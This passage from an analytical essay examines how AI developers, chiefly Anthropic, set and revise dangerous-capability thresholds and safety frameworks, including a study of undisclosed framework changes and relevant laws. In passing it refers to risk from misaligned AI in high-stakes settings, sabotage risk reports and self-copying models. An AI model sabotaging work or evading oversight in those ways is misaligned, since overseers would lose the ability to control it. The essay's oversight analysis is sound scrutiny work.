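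Both companies' choices can be defended for some scenarios. OpenAI's is easier to defend for propaganda, if a shortage of text isn't what limits propagandists. Google DeepMind's is easier to defend for manipulation in long, personal conversations, where the manipulator may already have the victim's attention. A company that drops the persuasion category still needs to test persuasion as a step in other harms. A phishing attack, for example, depends on deceiving somebody, even if the company classifies it as a cyber risk.

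### The case against the relational view

Applying the relational view can take too long. Evaluators have to describe the actor, find the constraint and measure how much the model weakens it, and by then the company may have released a stronger model. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers must prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause it. Supporters of the relational view can reply that it defines danger without specifying who has to prove it, so a company can assume that a constraint has weakened until tests show otherwise, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in biology. But the company still needs a quick way to decide when to start assuming this, which will usually be a test score.

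Whether a capability counts as dangerous can also depend on which actors an evaluator considers, and assumptions about those actors are contested. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 gave significant uplift to novice and moderately skilled attackers in tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws, and could sometimes help experts. It also found that the model lacked abilities that real attacks need, such as operational security. A company that considered only state hackers might conclude from the same tests that the model changed little.

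The wording of a threshold leaves similar room for interpretation. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerned "significant help" to capable teams. Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview and many other models already met this wording if read literally, because they make people more productive in general. But it had meant a major change, such as constant access to a world-leading expert, so it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. In May 2026 it revised the wording to match the threat better. Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable, but it shows how much discretion a relational threshold can leave to the company that wants to use the model, which gives outsiders reason to care who may change the wording.

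General abilities are harder to assess because a model that makes a team somewhat faster at everything may not remove any single bottleneck, yet the team could finish a dangerous project in half the time. Evaluators can count time as a constraint, but they would have to repeat the analysis for every project the model might speed up. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold based on whether AI progress breaks its previous trend, instead of modeling specific paths to harm. Anthropic uses a similar threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress.

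With this kind of threshold, evaluators can treat a faster trend as a warning before they know which harms it might lead to, but they still have to judge whether AI caused the acceleration. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, its index of model capabilities was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The researchers it interviewed attributed the capability gains to human work, and it estimated that higher productivity had less than doubled the overall pace of progress, partly because experiments also need computing power.

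## Fixed thresholds and changing risk models

A published threshold is of little use if the company can move it after seeing a test result. But a threshold depends on a risk model, and a company that never revises its risk model may guard against the wrong danger.

Suppose a company promises in January to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a biology quiz. In June its new model scores 70%. The company announces that the knowledge the quiz tests does not help real attackers, and drops the threshold. A laboratory trial may have shown this, but a company that only wanted to release its model could make the same announcement.

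### The case for fixing and the case for revising

Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle disputes about a threshold while they design the tests, before anyone has a release date to meet. A fixed threshold also puts pressure on a company's staff. Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would make it treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content.

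Google DeepMind expects its thresholds to change as it regularly reassesses them. Anthropic has already abandoned one of its own. Its first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally set, did not call for those safeguards and should only prompt more tests.

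Anthropic had promised a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it also extended the interval to six months. It said the short deadline had led to rushed tests. That is plausible, but this change is harder to classify because a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would have done the same.

Even honest revisions can bias thresholds upward. Suppose a company has ten thresholds, of which four are too low, four are too high and two are right. Models cross the low ones first, so the company re-examines those, finds the mistakes and raises them. Nothing prompts it to check the four that are too high. Each correction is justified, but all the remaining errors make the company react too late. Reviewing every threshold on a fixed date would reduce this bias.

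### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI, this implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the required protections were ready.

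Anthropic's promise was always conditional, because a footnote contained an escape clause. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But GovAI also finds that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who took it that way.

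### The February 2026 rewrite

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause. It still promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop states from stealing a model, to the industry recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following on its own.

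Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its evidence often fell in the "zone of ambiguity", so crossing a threshold had not produced the agreement about risk that it had hoped for. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company, since RAND had described security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent. It also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

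GovAI mentions another reason, concerning the quality of the evidence. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

Two of these reasons, the ambiguity and the bad incentive, are about how well anyone can measure danger. The others are about politics, cost and competition. None of them is evidence that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. The rewrite mostly changed what the company was willing to promise by itself, and only slightly corrected its risk models. It may still have been the right decision, but its defenders have to show that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

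### What a risk report must contain

The new policy relies heavily on a written argument, the risk report, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each report has to include:

- the threat models and the criteria for choosing them;
- evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves, including test results;
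- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the absolute risk that remains under each threat model, and whether the company thinks a model has crossed a threshold;
- an overall rating, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk;
- changes since the previous report, including departures from the safeguards it described and any missed safety goals.

This format makes Anthropic connect its test results to its risk models, which a list of scores does not do. It also gives readers a series of dated judgements to compare. If a public release or an internal model significantly changes the risk assessment between reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis.

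Staff draft the report and collect criticism from inside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the analysis is adequate and how to respond. No rating automatically stops a release. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees this as an advantage because people have less reason to slant a report that can't automatically block a release.

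Some evidence supports Karnofsky's view. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, notes that two of the four risk ratings went up, including the one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which rose from "very low" to "low". But since neither rating rose above "low", the report doesn't show how frank Anthropic would be about a rating that might stop a profitable release.

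### Amendments up to version 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Specifies that the automated research threshold means doubling overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. States that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it. |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review, and requires its approval of the reviewers. |
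| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewords the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Rewords the automated research threshold again. Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something. Cuts the number of staff who must receive the unredacted report to at least 200. |

Some of these amendments, especially version 3.2, increase scrutiny. The smaller group of readers in version 3.4 reduces it, although other staff still get a copy with minimal redactions. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

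Outside review is required only when the Trust requests it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions prevent an outsider from judging the conclusions.

### Were promises broken?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. The old safety levels were meant to bind the company, so that if a safeguard was expensive, Anthropic would have to build it anyway or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but it judges the strength of its own argument and can change the policy at any time. Mowshowitz concludes that the policy is a plan of action and that outsiders have to trust the company.

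GovAI's analysts also disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection. But they think it could have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability level.

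It is fair to accuse Anthropic of breaking promises, even though there was an escape clause. People who chose to work there or argued against regulation because of its pledge could reasonably feel misled, and GovAI accepts that some people lost trust. But it goes too far to say that nothing in the policy binds Anthropic. Outsiders can check whether a report came out on time and whether the Trust approved the reviewers. Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model that meets the automated research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or are close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. However, Anthropic can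 amend these rules too, and it decides whether either situation applies.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive later announced, on 30 November, a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company acted cautiously without the old pledge, as it did with the restricted release of Mythos Preview, but outsiders could not count on that in advance.

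After reading the August risk report, Mowshowitz admitted being wrong to doubt the value of these reports, since Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose.

### How often companies change their frameworks without saying so

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of a revision readers can learn about from the developer's own account of it. Zhu collected the available versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, together with their changelogs, announcements and marked-up comparisons. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions, producing 710 entries, and called a change material if it affected one of six things:

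- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or trigger;
- who has to act;
- how strong the obligation is;
- what the developer discloses;
- what happens as a result.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what changed. The strict measure counts a change as silent unless a reader of the account would know that this specific commitment had changed and in which direction. The lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the account doesn't identify it even as part of a broader class of changes.

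| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
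| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four revisions were by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict measure, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In one case, Google DeepMind had defined a threshold as substantially speeding up AI progress, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and referred only to "historical rates", but its announcement said it had sharpened its thresholds.

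For most of its smaller revisions, Anthropic publishes a "redline", a copy of the policy with every change marked. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. In the announcement, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

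Zhu's strict figure falls from 64% to 49% if whole sections are counted instead of individual commitments. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two more Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the lenient figure of 30% is more dependable. Both models' coding also supported the finding that most changes were weakenings.

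Zhu measured whether changes were disclosed, not whether they were justified. Anthropic's 2024 decision about models that copy themselves would count as a weakening even if the reasons for it were good. Leaving a change out of a changelog also doesn't show that anyone meant to hide it, because the people who write the changelog may describe only the changes they care about most.

### Four tests for a revision

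Outsiders can ask four questions to help them tell a revision that reflects learning from one that is merely convenient.

1. Did the company announce the change? It should show the old and new wording of every commitment, not just describe the general direction.
2. Which evidence prompted it? A trial result or an incident can show that a risk model was wrong. High costs or a competitor's behaviour may be good reasons to change a promise, but they say nothing about how dangerous the model is.
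3. Could it have gone the other way? The company should be able to name a result that would have made it tighten the threshold. A review on a date set in advance is more convincing than one that starts when a model is about to cross the line.
4. Who reviewed it? Ideally, somebody with access to all the evidence and nothing to gain from a release examined the change before it took effect.

A company can pass the first test and fail the others, for instance by openly announcing a change that benefits only the company. A change can also fail several tests and turn out to be correct.

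### Applying the tests to automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research several times. Until February 2026, it had a lower threshold for a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with dangerous goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which kept only a higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

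This change does badly on most of the tests. Anthropic did not mention it in the announcement or provide a redline. The company had evidence that the old threshold was hard to measure, but not that a model capable of entry-level research was harmless. It could instead have assumed that Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, as it had done for Opus 4 with the biological weapons threshold. Anthropic's rules require the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, but no outside reviewer has to agree.

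In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Outsiders therefore got much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, though there was no longer a fixed point at which Anthropic had to provide it.

Anthropic handled the July amendment to the remaining threshold better, publishing a redline and explaining the problem it wanted to fix. If AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down by the same amount, overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this should not count as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. The amendment makes the threshold harder to cross. The company cited issues that had come up in discussion, not a new test result.

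Later events are some evidence that the new wording was not just a way to stay below the threshold. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's public findings and thought that it had been crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

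On 10 November, about four months after the change, Anthropic stated in a filing to US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This conclusion was apparently unwelcome. But the filing was a prospectus for investors, some of whom may welcome fast progress, and companies have legal reasons to disclose risks in a prospectus. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it would be in a setting where it could only hurt the company.

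Outside review was also incomplete. METR examined how Anthropic applied the threshold after the amendment, not whether the amendment was a good idea. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

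If the threshold is crossed, the policy requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, though it doesn't require a pause in every case. Anthropic must also become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that last goal as completed for biological and chemical weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. The page keeps the goal's original wording and target date, so readers can compare the result with the plan.

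### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on risk modelling. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write scenarios for each systemic risk (a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) and base their risk modelling on them. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has good reason to think that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds.

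According to Zhu, the code also requires signatories to assess their framework at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why they updated it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The law doesn't define "material" or prescribe a method of risk modelling. According to GovAI, it also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

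New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Both the EU code and the California law, SB 53, let developers choose their own thresholds. Both require reasons for a revision but not a list of every commitment that changed, so a company can comply with a general explanation that omits many individual changes. Zhu found no sign that SB 53 had reduced silent changes. By the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in revisions before the law took effect and 67% in those after, although these figures cover only three revisions before and five after.

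Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The AI Office already receives the updated frameworks, so it could check the list against the old and new versions. But it would also need the test results and the risk model behind the change to judge whether a weaker threshold was justified.
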